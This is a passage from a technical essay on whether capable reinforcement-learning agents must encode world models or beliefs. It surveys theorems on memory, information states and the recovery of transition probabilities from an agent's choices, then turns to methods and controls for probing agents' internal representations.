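*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures memory by how many steps back an agent must look, rather than how many bits it must keep. (The T-maze cue is one bit, but it lies 50 steps back.) The paper proves that, for the optimal policies that look back least, choosing actions requires looking back no further than estimating action values does, and estimating action values requires looking back no further than predicting both rewards and observations does. The gap between choosing actions and predicting can be large. In one set of tasks, simulated robots receive all their reward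 at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The current observation is enough to choose the best movement, but predicting the final reward takes the whole episode. In another task, the agent has to keep repeating the first symbol it saw, for as many as 831 steps. It only has to look back two steps, because it can copy its own last action.

### Hidden facts that don't matter

In the unmodified T-maze, the belief is small and most of it is at least useful for estimating values. Lambrechts and colleagues also describe a version with extra hidden variables that affect nothing. Each variable drifts in Gaussian steps of variance 1, and the agent observes it with noise of the same variance.

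An ideal reasoner would also track these variables, and its belief about each one is a bell curve. After the first few steps, each new reading moves the curve's centre about 62% of the way toward that reading. The centre can be any real number, so no fixed number of bits can store it exactly, and ten such variables need ten running estimates. But the optimal policy still needs one bit, and state values still depend only on the position.

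The summary is still an information state without the extra variables, because position and layout predict the reward and their own next values as well as before. They can't predict the agent's next observation, which now includes the noisy readings, but neither of the two conditions requires this. Subramanian and colleagues treat the ability to predict observations as a separate, stronger property that helps to establish the second condition but isn't necessary for it. An agent can therefore plan perfectly with a summary that is useless for predicting much of what it will see.

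### How small can the memory be?

The T-maze agent's one-bit memory isn't an information state. Together, the memory and the current observation predict rewards correctly, but not their own next values, because they don't determine whether the next cell is the junction. So even the two conditions of Subramanian and colleagues are stricter than optimal control requires.

Two histories can share a memory state only if some action is optimal after both of them now, and the same holds after every further sequence of actions and observations that could follow either one. Grouping histories by their current optimal action alone can merge too many. In the T-maze, "up" and "down" histories both call for going right all along the corridor, but an agent that merged them would reach the junction with no record of which way to turn. The minimum for the T-maze is therefore two groups, one for each cue.

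A finite-state controller works with such groups directly. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) defines it as a finite set of nodes, each of which selects an action, with edges that determine the next node from the observation received. Both choices may be random. Four nodes are enough for the T-maze. Two of them, one for each cue, move the agent right, and the controller stays in the same node while the agent observes corridor. When the agent observes the junction, the controller switches to the turning node for that cue. The same four nodes work for a corridor of any length, while the number of possible beliefs grows with the length.

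The controller can run without computing any probabilities, though its designer may well have used beliefs. In the construction that *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes, an initial belief determines the starting node, and from then on the controller responds to observations directly. A node also doesn't have to correspond to a belief. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that an agent may have the same belief twice and be in a different node each time. A probe could handle this by learning that several nodes stand for one belief. But the T-maze controller uses one node for dozens of beliefs, so no probe could recover the position from the node.

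*Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) notes that finite controllers can't always be optimal because some problems have an infinitely large optimal policy, though a finite controller can remember an event from arbitrarily long ago. According to *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013), a finite controller can come as close to optimal as desired, but it may need a very large number of nodes.

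When an agent's memory is too small for the task, its best policy may be to act randomly. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give an example with three hidden states, two actions and no observations. If the agent also has no memory and must follow the same rule at every step, its best policy is to choose at random, taking one of the actions about 39% of the time. An agent that tracked the full belief would always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

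### Summaries that are nearly sufficient

A trained network is unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly, so it matters what happens when a summary only comes close. Subramanian and colleagues define an approximate information state as a summary *Z* together with a reward estimate *r̂* and a transition estimate *P̂*, which satisfy

|*E*[*R* | *h*, *a*] − *r̂*(*Z*, *a*)| ≤ *ε*

*d*(*P*(*Z′* | *h*, *a*), *P̂*(*Z′* | *Z*, *a*)) ≤ *δ*

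for every history and action. These are the two earlier conditions with some error allowed, and *d* is a distance between probability distributions. Suppose the agent plans as if the two estimates were exact. For a discounted task without an end, Sinha and Mahajan state the bound on how much reward it loses, compared with the best policy based on the full history, as

loss ≤ 2/(1 − *γ*) × [*ε* + *γ* *δ* *ρ*(*V̂*)]

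The term *ρ*(*V̂*) measures how much the planned values differ between summaries. If *d* is the total variation distance, *ρ*(*V̂*) is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. Errors in predicting the next summary do more harm when these values differ more, and none when they are all equal. The fraction in front reflects how errors accumulate over future steps. For example, with *γ* = 0.9, *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.02 and values between 0 and 2, the agent loses at most 0.56.

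The bound guarantees good performance for an agent with a good approximate information state, but an agent can also perform well without one. In the T-maze, suppose *Z* is the remembered cue and the current observation, and the agent plans with a crude model in which every step right along the corridor has a 1-in-50 chance of reaching the junction. The model predicts rewards perfectly but is badly wrong in the last cell before the junction, where the chance is really 100%. The bound therefore allows a loss many times greater than 1.46, the most that any policy can earn from the start. Yet the agent still goes right and then follows the cue, so it loses nothing.

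This limits what one can infer from a successful agent, but such summaries can still be useful. Sinha and Mahajan report experiments in which researchers trained recurrent agents to reduce the two prediction errors as well as to earn reward. This significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated grid worlds, but brought no measurable gain for agents whose value estimator could already see the true state during training.

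### When the whole belief becomes necessary

The rule for merging histories also shows when an agent can't merge any that lead to different beliefs. Suppose the same sequence of actions and observations could follow either of two such histories, and at the end of it no single action is optimal in both cases. An agent with the same memory after both histories would still have the same memory at the end of the sequence, so it would choose in the same way and be wrong in at least one case. If every pair of different beliefs has such a sequence, and the agent's own behaviour can bring it about, an optimal agent's memory must distinguish all the beliefs.

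A small change gives the T-maze this property. Once per episode, at an unpredictable step, the agent is offered a sure payment *c* to stop where it is. It should accept if *c* is greater than *V*(*x*), the value of walking on. It should accept an offer of 2 in the first cell but refuse it halfway along. If *c* can be any amount between 1 and 4, then for any two positions there is an offer it should accept at one and refuse at the other. Position used to matter only for estimating values, but the agent now needs it to decide whether to accept. Because the agent also needs the cue for the junction, an optimal policy requires the full 6.67 bits until the offer arrives.

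Wentworth's regulator had to store its whole posterior for the same reason. It stored its data before it knew which game it would face. However, the offers don't require an agent to track the irrelevant variables unless some offer depends on them.

The decisions must also vary in the right way. Nayebi proves that bets at even odds may not be enough, however many events they cover, because the agent only needs to know which outcome is more likely. To bet well at varying odds, it needs to know the probabilities themselves, as the corridor robot did when its jobs varied in risk. Nayebi extends the argument to agents that only perform well on average.

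## When does competence at many goals force a world model?

An agent with one fixed task can sometimes succeed by remembering a single bit, while an agent that must accept or refuse bets at any odds needs exact probabilities. Recent theorems extend this contrast from memory to predictive models, some by varying the environment and others by varying the goal. They show that the choices of a competent enough agent reveal how its environment works, but not how the agent represents that knowledge.

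### Changing the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision in an environment of variables that influence one another, such as air pressure, rain and a barometer reading. An intervention changes one of these variables from outside. A causal model predicts the result of every intervention, which a table of correlations can't do. For example, low barometer readings are correlated with rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain.

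Suppose that carrying an umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 50%, and that the natural chance is *p*. Someone tells the agent that a machine will force rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. Rain now has probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If an optimal agent starts taking its umbrella once *q* reaches 0.375, then *p* must be 0.2. The proof applies this method to mixtures of interventions on every variable that affects the agent's success, and the switching points determine both the strength and the direction of the causal links.

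An optimal agent reveals the exact causal model, except in a few finely tuned environments. If the agent has regret of up to *δ* under every such mixture, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to *δ* for small *δ*. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment that determines its reward, so it doesn't cover most of reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such tasks. The extended result still assumes very broad competence, because the agent has to adapt to interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe.

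### Changing the goal

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, that the agent fully observes the state, and that every state can be reached from every other.

Goals consist of conditions that the agent must meet now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A composite goal offers alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, based on the goal and its history. It counts as competent, with failure rate *δ* and depth *n*, if its chance of achieving each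 goal of depth up to *n* is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

The corridor robot can illustrate the proof if it now has a sensor that reads its cell number and a slippery floor to deal with. When it tries to roll right from cell 3, it reaches cell 4 with probability *p* = 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. An experimenter who doesn't know *p* gives it a goal with two alternatives:

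- Roll left first. Then try the move from cell 3 ten times, and succeed at most *k* times.
- Roll right first. Then try the move from cell 3 ten times, and succeed more than *k* times.

The first action commits the robot to one side of a bet. After that it can only keep returning to cell 3 and trying again, and the number of successes depends on chance. The chance of at most 7 successes is 32%, and the chance of at most 8 is 62%. A perfect robot therefore rolls right first for every *k* up to 7, and left first from *k* = 8. The switch comes at the median number of successes, so the experimenter estimates *p* as (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75. With 100 attempts the switch would come at 80, and the estimate would be 0.795. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

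An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong *k*, but not very far from the median, because there one side of the bet is much more likely to win than the other. The general bound on the error is

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

where *P* is the true transition probability and *P̂* the estimate. Each attempt takes two subgoals, so 50 attempts need a depth of 101. For *P* = 0.8 the error is then at most 0.057 if the agent is perfect, and at most 0.08 if it achieves only half the best success rate. Greater depth can make up for very poor performance. An agent with a tenth of the best success rate still reveals *P* to within 0.018 if it keeps this up on goals of depth 10,001.

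The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a move causes an accident once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 101 allows an error of 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, more than four times the true probability. An agent could be excellent at all these goals without representing that the accident can happen.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The experiment used a simpler kind of bet, which sets a run of successes against a run of failures. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

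| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced it further, probably because the model recovered at depth 50 was already almost as accurate as the agent's own. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely on some of the goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

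However, these agents were model-based. Each used an explicit estimate of the transition probabilities to choose its side of every bet. The experiment shows that the recovery procedure can read out a model known to be there from the agents' choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

Even a perfect transition function leaves some causal questions open. If two parts of a state change together, the transition function usually doesn't reveal which influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Nayebi adds that the transition function doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a lamp lights. In one version a button does nothing, and in the other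 it reverses the result. The lamp lights half the time in both versions, with or without a press, so their transition functions are the same. But if the lamp has just lit without a press, pressing the button would have made no difference in the first version and would have kept the lamp dark in the second.

### Goals that force nothing

An agent can be competent at an unlimited number of goals without knowing anything about its environment. The goals have no deadlines, and in an environment that meets the assumptions, an agent that moves at random is certain to reach every state eventually. It therefore always achieves any goal that only lists states to visit, however long the list. The either-or goals are different because they specify what must happen at the next step after a move, and because the better alternative depends on the value of *p*.

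These goals are also close to direct questions. The robot's first action indicates whether the move from cell 3 is more likely than not to succeed more than *k* times in ten. Unsurprisingly, an agent that answers enough of these questions correctly encodes the probabilities. More interestingly, one can ask them using ordinary instructions about reaching states and taking actions, and the agent needs to be competent at only a small subset of all possible goals.

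Myopic goals, which an agent must achieve with its first action, reveal no transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal. The argument also works when one action is strictly best, because one can make the differences between actions arbitrarily small without changing which is best, and then set the probabilities almost anywhere. For example, a robot that has to be in cell 4 at the next step only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, not whether the chance is 80% or 8%.

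"General Agents Contain World Models" concludes that world models become necessary only for goals with several steps. This is true for the class of goals it considers, but only because none of them asks the agent to weigh its chances against a gamble with independently set odds. Wentworth's regulator needed exact probabilities even for a single decision, because the tasks it might be given varied in risk. Repeated attempts are another way to vary the odds.

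Most of the theorem also does not apply to an agent with a single task. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal policy for one non-constant reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. If each action has five possible outcomes, the transition function has 400 independent probabilities, so the policy contains about a ninth of a bit for each. That is only enough information to record the best action in each state. The delivery robot's fixed table is such a policy, and no amount of skill at that one delivery would require it to contain more information.

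### Random choices and average performance

The proof assumes an agent that never randomizes, but many reinforcement learning algorithms train policies that do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the result still holds for such policies as long as *δ* is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a coin at every bet always has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. With 100 attempts and *P* = 0.8, the new bound on the error is 0.066 for *δ* = 0.1 and 0.098 for *δ* = 0.4.

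Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. With ten attempts, the two sides of the original bet cover all 1,024 sequences of success and failure. The new goals offer a choice between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. For the slippery corridor, the experimenter can compare one failure, which has probability 0.2, with a run of successes. Seven successes in a row have probability 0.210 and eight have 0.168, so a perfect robot bets on seven successes but not on eight. This places *p* between about 0.797 and 0.812. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* in the original bound.

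This precision depends on competence that nobody could observe directly. With runs of up to 100 attempts, the most informative bet for *p* = 0.8 compares 100 successes in a row with about 14 failures in a row. Each has a probability of around one in five billion, so neither the agent nor a tester would ever see either side win. The definition of competence still applies, because it compares the agent's chance with the best possible one. In the original bets, by contrast, the better side always has at least a one-half chance of winning.

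A more serious problem for trained agents is that the theorem requires competence at every goal in the set. Nayebi replaces this requirement with a limit on average regret and also allows random choices. The proof separates clear bets from close ones. Choosing the wrong side when the chances are 75% and 25% loses two thirds of the achievable success, so an agent with low average regret rarely makes this mistake. In a close bet, a mistake adds little regret, so low average regret barely constrains which side the agent chooses. But only values of *k* near the median give close bets, so mistakes in them can't distort the estimate very much.

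For any margin *γ* between 0 and ½, which sets how far from 50% a chance must be for a bet to count as clear, Nayebi's bound is

mean error ≤ *t*/√*n* + *δ̄*/*c* + terms of order 1/*n*

with *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*) and *t* = √[(1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)]. Here *δ̄* is the average regret, and *n* counts attempts instead of depth. A margin of 0.25 gives *c* = 2/3 and *t* = √3. If the average regret is 0.02, the leading terms are 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20 for 100 attempts and 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 for 10,000. (The remaining terms add about 0.035 in the first case and almost nothing in the second.) Unlike in the worst-case theorem, more attempts can't bring the bound down to zero, because the part that comes from regret remains.

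These numbers are weaker than they look, because the average gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state. An agent that always bets on "at most *k*", as if no transition ever happened, is wrong only when *k* is below the median. For a transition with probability *p*, that is a share of about *p* of the bets. In an environment with 50 states, transition probabilities average 1/50, so this agent's average regret is at most about 0.02 without any information about the transitions. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent has such information unless its average regret is below roughly one divided by the number of states.

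*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the conclusion to the part of the environment that the agent can act on. An affordance is a state paired with an action that achieves its intended result there. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. The paper shows that if a deterministic agent rarely exceeds a set regret on tasks made up of such actions, its policy encodes a partial model that covers only the affordances.

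The error bound in this case holds with high probability. If the agent exceeds a regret of 0.1 on at most 5% of tasks of depth 100, the recovered probability for an afforded pair is off by more than about 0.105 in at most 2.8% of cases. The calculation assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which seems unlikely for a trained agent, since one wrong belief could cause failures on many tasks. In the experiments, a language model predicts the results of moving blocks, and searching only afforded actions leads to better plans, but the experiments don't test the recovery of these probabilities.

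### When the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the full state. Cifuentes and Nayebi both answer this question, but they give the agent different goals.

In Cifuentes's version, the agent receives only observations, while the goals still refer to the true states. The same bound holds, even if all states look alike. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor is dead and it receives the same bet about the move from cell 3. After its first action, it can roll around at random, and it will eventually try the move ten times without knowing when. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so its best first action still depends on *p*. Unless its designer built in knowledge of *p*, the robot could only have acquired it from someone who saw the true states and scored its attempts.

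Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, because the robot can achieve a goal without finding out that it has done so. If the goals referred to observations, a robot with a dead sensor could be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor. The result might also fail if time mattered, because random movement would no longer be a perfect strategy. It does not show that an agent tracks the hidden state, because an agent can win these bets while ignoring every observation.

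In Nayebi's version, the agent bets on future observations. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences. Given its history, the agent bets on whether the actions will produce a sequence in the set, before the environment carries them out. In the T-maze, for example, the agent can see the same plain corridor after a history that began with "up" and after one that began with "down". The test is whether walking to the junction and turning up will reveal the treasure. The correct bets for the two histories are opposite, so an agent whose memory is the same after both must do badly after at least one of them.

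The memory theorem gives a lower bound on the average regret of an agent whose memory merges histories that call for different bets. Suppose we draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and a test for each pair. Let *q* be the share of draws in which the agent's memory merges the two histories although the correct bets are opposite and clear by a margin *γ*. The average regret is then at least *q* × *c*/2, with *c* as before. For example, if *q* is 30% and the margin is 0.25, a wrong bet loses two thirds of the achievable success. The agent makes one wrong bet per merged pair, or the equivalent if it randomizes, so it loses an average of one third over the two histories. Its regret over all draws is therefore at least 0.10. An agent with regret below 0.10 must merge such histories in fewer than 30% of draws. The theorem still allows an agent to merge two histories if no test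 gives them opposite and clear bets.

Optimal bets at even odds still don't reveal the agent's predictive state, which is the list of probabilities it would need for all the tests. Nayebi's counterexample has four hidden states. The environment starts in one of two states, and the first observation is the same in both. After that, the agent sees only zeros if it started in one state and only ones if it started in the other, whatever it does. Zeros could have a probability of 0.6 in one version of this environment and 0.9 in another. Only two futures are possible, and all zeros is the likelier one in both versions, so the best bet on any test is "yes" if the test's set includes the all-zeros sequence and "no" otherwise. An optimal agent therefore gives the same answers in both versions, although the probabilities differ.

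Varying the odds solves this problem. The agent now chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, whose chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of 10%, an optimal agent prefers the test to six of them in the first version and to nine in the second. The share of lotteries it turns down gives 0.6 and 0.9. In general, with *K* lotteries,

mean squared error ≤ 2*δ̄* + 1/(4*K*²)

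For ten lotteries and no regret, this allows a typical error of 0.05. An average regret of 0.02 raises the allowed error to about 0.21, because mistakes on close bets add little regret. The tests can be a single action long, so an agent may need accurate predictions even if it has no long-term goals. Nayebi must also assume that the rules by which the predictions change from step to step are linear in order to recover those rules.

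| | Goals about true states | Goals about future observations |
|---|---|---|
| Competence assumed | More than half the best success rate on every goal | Low regret on average |
| What the choices reveal | Transition probabilities between hidden states | Probabilities of observations, if the odds vary |
| What the agent must remember | Nothing about its observations | Differences between histories that reverse a clear bet |

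Cifuentes's theorem implies that the robot with the dead sensor must know how slippery the floor is, while Nayebi's doesn't require it to know anything about the corridor. The two results are consistent because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, and goals about observations can't be used to distinguish those mechanisms. Only Nayebi's theorem is relevant to whether an agent must keep track of where it is, since Cifuentes's agent doesn't need any record of what it has seen.

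### A model in the policy and a model in the network

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem supports the search for world models inside networks. They argue that the policy is a function of the network's activations, so a model that the policy encodes must be in the activations too. This is true of all the activations the network could produce across all possible goals, taken together, but the activations on any one occasion need not contain the model.

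Each query gives the agent one goal and returns one action. For the slippery corridor with 100 attempts, the agent rolls right first when *k* is 79 and left first when *k* is 80. Each time, its activations need to contain only one bit, the answer to that bet. A lookup table with one row for each *k* would behave the same way. No row would contain the number 0.8, but an observer finds it by locating the row where the answers change. In a network, the same information could be spread over the weights that turn goals into actions. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a probe will find transition probabilities in an agent's activations while the agent pursues an ordinary goal.

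Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent must acquire the information in a transition function, however it is trained. But their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with a model, and it doesn't rule out an agent that is model-free in the usual sense and stores this information only as a very large set of good responses.

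Querying behaviour has advantages over probing. The same procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions, and it needs neither training nor access to the agent's weights. When a trained probe succeeds, it may be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. The recovery procedure avoids this ambiguity because the only environment-specific information it contains is the lists of states and actions. It even recovers false beliefs, if the agent acts almost optimally given those beliefs.

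Queries can miss knowledge that a probe would find. An agent might have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that it loses the bets. Many agents can't be queried at all, because they were trained on one reward and have no input for a goal.

Richens and colleagues also suspect that causal tests of internal models, such as overwriting the robot's stored position, are circular. They argue that requiring an agent to adapt as if the world had changed amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. But researchers can run such a test without assuming that the robot will adapt. If it carries on as before, they learn that it wasn't using what they changed.

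## What would a probe have to show to test these claims?

Experiments can show whether trained agents meet a theorem's assumptions. They can also test the broader generalisation that capable agents model their world, which nobody has proved and which people usually have in mind when they cite Conant and Ashby. But they can't refute a theorem. If an agent seemed to meet every condition of Richens and colleagues' theorem, but the transition probabilities recovered from its choices were far outside the error bound, we should conclude that someone had made a mistake or that the agent didn't meet the conditions.

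The table lists what each version of the claim predicts for an agent trained on a single reward. For the theorems, the last column gives findings that would show the theorem doesn't apply to the agent.

| Version of the claim | Prediction for an agent trained on one reward | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby's theorem | None about its memory | Nothing a probe could find |
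| The belief theorem of Virgo and colleagues | An observer can interpret it as having beliefs, perhaps trivial ones | Nothing a probe could find |
| The internal model principle | If it removes all error from a class of disturbances, its state reproduces their dynamics | Complete removal of the error without such a copy |
| Optimal control with hidden state | Its memory separates histories that require different actions, now or later | Optimal play with a memory that merges those histories |
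| The theorems of Wentworth and Nayebi on varied bets | Nothing beyond what its one task requires | Low regret on varied bets, with a memory that merges histories calling for clearly opposite bets |
| The theorems of Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes on many goals | Nothing beyond a good action in each state | Competence at the goals, but choices that yield the wrong transition probabilities |
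| Generalisation: capable agents track the hidden facts that matter to their task | Probes decode those facts in new environments, better than the controls do, and editing them changes the agent's actions | Capable agents in which thorough probing finds no such facts |
| Generalisation: capable agents predict the effects of actions | Probes decode the outcomes of actions the agent doesn't take, and editing them changes its choice | Capable agents with no such predictions |

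One clear counterexample would refute a generalisation about every capable agent, but not one about most of them.

The theorems on varied bets and many goals hardly constrain the agents in most probing studies. Researchers usually trained these agents on one reward, and haven't shown that they are competent at the range of goals the recovery theorems assume. Checking this would take many tests. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Nayebi's family of goals contains about 100,000 bets if each covers 50 attempts at a move. The blind navigator accepts many targets, but each target is a place to reach, not an either-or bet. A map in its memory would therefore support the generalisation without testing those theorems.

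Probing networks trained to predict observations can't test the generalisation either. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict the next frames of Atari games. The probes decoded the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an *R*² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Because both networks were trained to model the game, this is no evidence that an agent rewarded only for a high score would keep track of the ball.

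### How a probing study works

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, probes agents trained on reward in environments simple enough to measure exactly. Each environment is a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that changes state in response to each symbol it receives. The agent chooses the symbol at about half of the steps, and the other symbols are random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent has to finish on even. Allchin can calculate the best achievable success rate, and can therefore score an agent's performance and its memory separately.

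Allchin then probes the frozen agent on fresh episodes, training a linear classifier to predict the automaton's state from the activations in 70% of the episodes and reporting its accuracy on the other 30%. The data is split by episode because neighbouring steps can be very similar. If they fell on both sides of the split, a probe could do well on one step by having memorised the step before it.

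Raw accuracy is misleading when some states are much more common than others. The delivery robot in the corridor stops at cell 4 and spends most of its time parked there. Suppose researchers record 1,000 moments, with the robot at cell 4 in 880 of them, and a probe predicts its cell with 90% accuracy. Always guessing "cell 4" would score 88%. If the robot was at cell 3 in 20 of the other moments, a decoder could also reach 90% from the current sensor reading alone, by guessing cell 4 for every door and cell 3 for every wall, so the probe's score is no evidence that the robot remembers anything.

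Allchin corrects for common states with a measure called recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. For the robot this is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another remedy is to compute the accuracy for each cell separately and average the results. The constant guess then scores only 17%, and the decoder that uses the sensor reading scores 33%.

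### Choosing a decoder

A linear probe can miss information that a layer doesn't encode linearly. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an *R*² of −0.27, worse than guessing the average, while a small neural network probe reached 0.91.

A nonlinear decoder may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. DIAMOND has connections that carry image detail directly to its later layers, so the small decoder network may just have learned to find a ball in a picture. A fair comparison would train an equally powerful decoder on the raw pixels.

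*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter. McMillen and Yilmaz probed FloWM, a video prediction network whose memory is a grid of floor cells, for the positions of coloured blocks sliding around a room. Their simpler probe applied one linear map to each cell separately, while their larger probe, a neural network with 7 million parameters, took in the whole grid. Both probes were about 96% accurate for blocks inside the camera's field of view. For blocks outside it, the simpler probe located 66% and the larger one 89%. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the larger probe computes part of the answer itself. But the larger probe can also combine information from different cells, so some of the extra blocks may already have been in the memory, spread over neighbouring cells.

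Some researchers avoid choosing a format by estimating the mutual information between memory and state. They can, for example, train a decoder that outputs probabilities and measure its average log-loss *L* on new data. The mutual information is at least *H* − *L*, where *H* is the entropy of the state. For six equally likely cells, *H* is 2.58 bits, so a decoder with a loss of 1 bit shows that the memory holds at least 1.58 bits about the robot's position. A poor decoder makes this estimate too low, and testing on the training data can make it too high. Even if the estimate were exact, a robot that stored only a raw log would score no lower, and an untrained recurrent network could score just as well if its random updates never gave two histories the same memory.

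### What the controls rule out

Untrained networks are the most important comparison for any claim about what training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted whether film reviews were favourable with better than chance accuracy. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responses" because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests. Random weights scramble the input but keep some of its information, and a random recurrent network likewise keeps traces of recent observations. Comparing trained networks with random ones removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

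A probe may also succeed because the agent's input already contains the answer in an easy form. Li and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that a world model be "learned", and running the same kind of probe on the raw observations tests for it. In Breakout, Zhang could decode the paddle's position from raw pixels with an *R*² of 0.999, as well as from IRIS itself, so finding it in IRIS is not evidence that IRIS learned it. By contrast, the same test failed to decode the ball's position from raw pixels, with an *R*² of −1.31. For an agent with a memory, the comparison should include earlier observations and actions, since the agent may just be storing the last few.

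Shuffling the labels, so that each recorded memory is paired with the state from some other moment, should reduce a probe's accuracy to chance. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the analysis, such as test data leaking into training. But passing this check doesn't show that a probe is too weak to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a harder test for probes of language models. In a control task, every word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

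| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was hardly better than the linear probe at the real task, and it could learn almost any labelling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A probe on an untrained network can be selective too, so high selectivity alone does not show that training produced the encoding.

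Control tasks also need care when researchers adapt them to agents. One could assign each cell of a maze a random colour and train the probe to predict the colour of the agent's current cell. This is a reasonable control for a probe that predicts the distance to the exit, since a probe that does equally well on both tasks may have memorised the maze. But if the probe is meant to predict which cell the agent is in, a memory that encodes the cell will also make its colour easy to predict. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with language. Its new probe scored 74% on a control task with random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper considers whether the representations may themselves contain the information needed for the control task.

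Held-out environments test for a different kind of memorisation. A probe trained and tested in one house could learn that a certain pattern of activity occurs in the kitchen, even if the agent has no general way to represent position. If the probe still works in houses new to both the probe and the agent, this kind of memorisation can't explain its success.

### Information that an agent doesn't use

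All these controls concern what the memory contains. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four prediction-trained models on a task of pushing a block into place. Linear probes decoded the state almost equally well from all four, with an *R*² of 0.89 or 0.90, but the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

Allchin tests whether an agent uses the state information that a probe finds. The test pushes the activations in the direction the probe associates with a different state, and checks whether the agent switches to the action that would be right in that state. It compares the result with pushes of the same size in random directions. In seven agents that had received extra training to predict the state, the action switched as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with at most 21% for random pushes. Five training runs used reward alone, in a task where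 the string has to end with 101. The state was decodable in these runs, but the action switched in anywhere from 4% to 47% of cases, and two of the runs did no better than random pushes.

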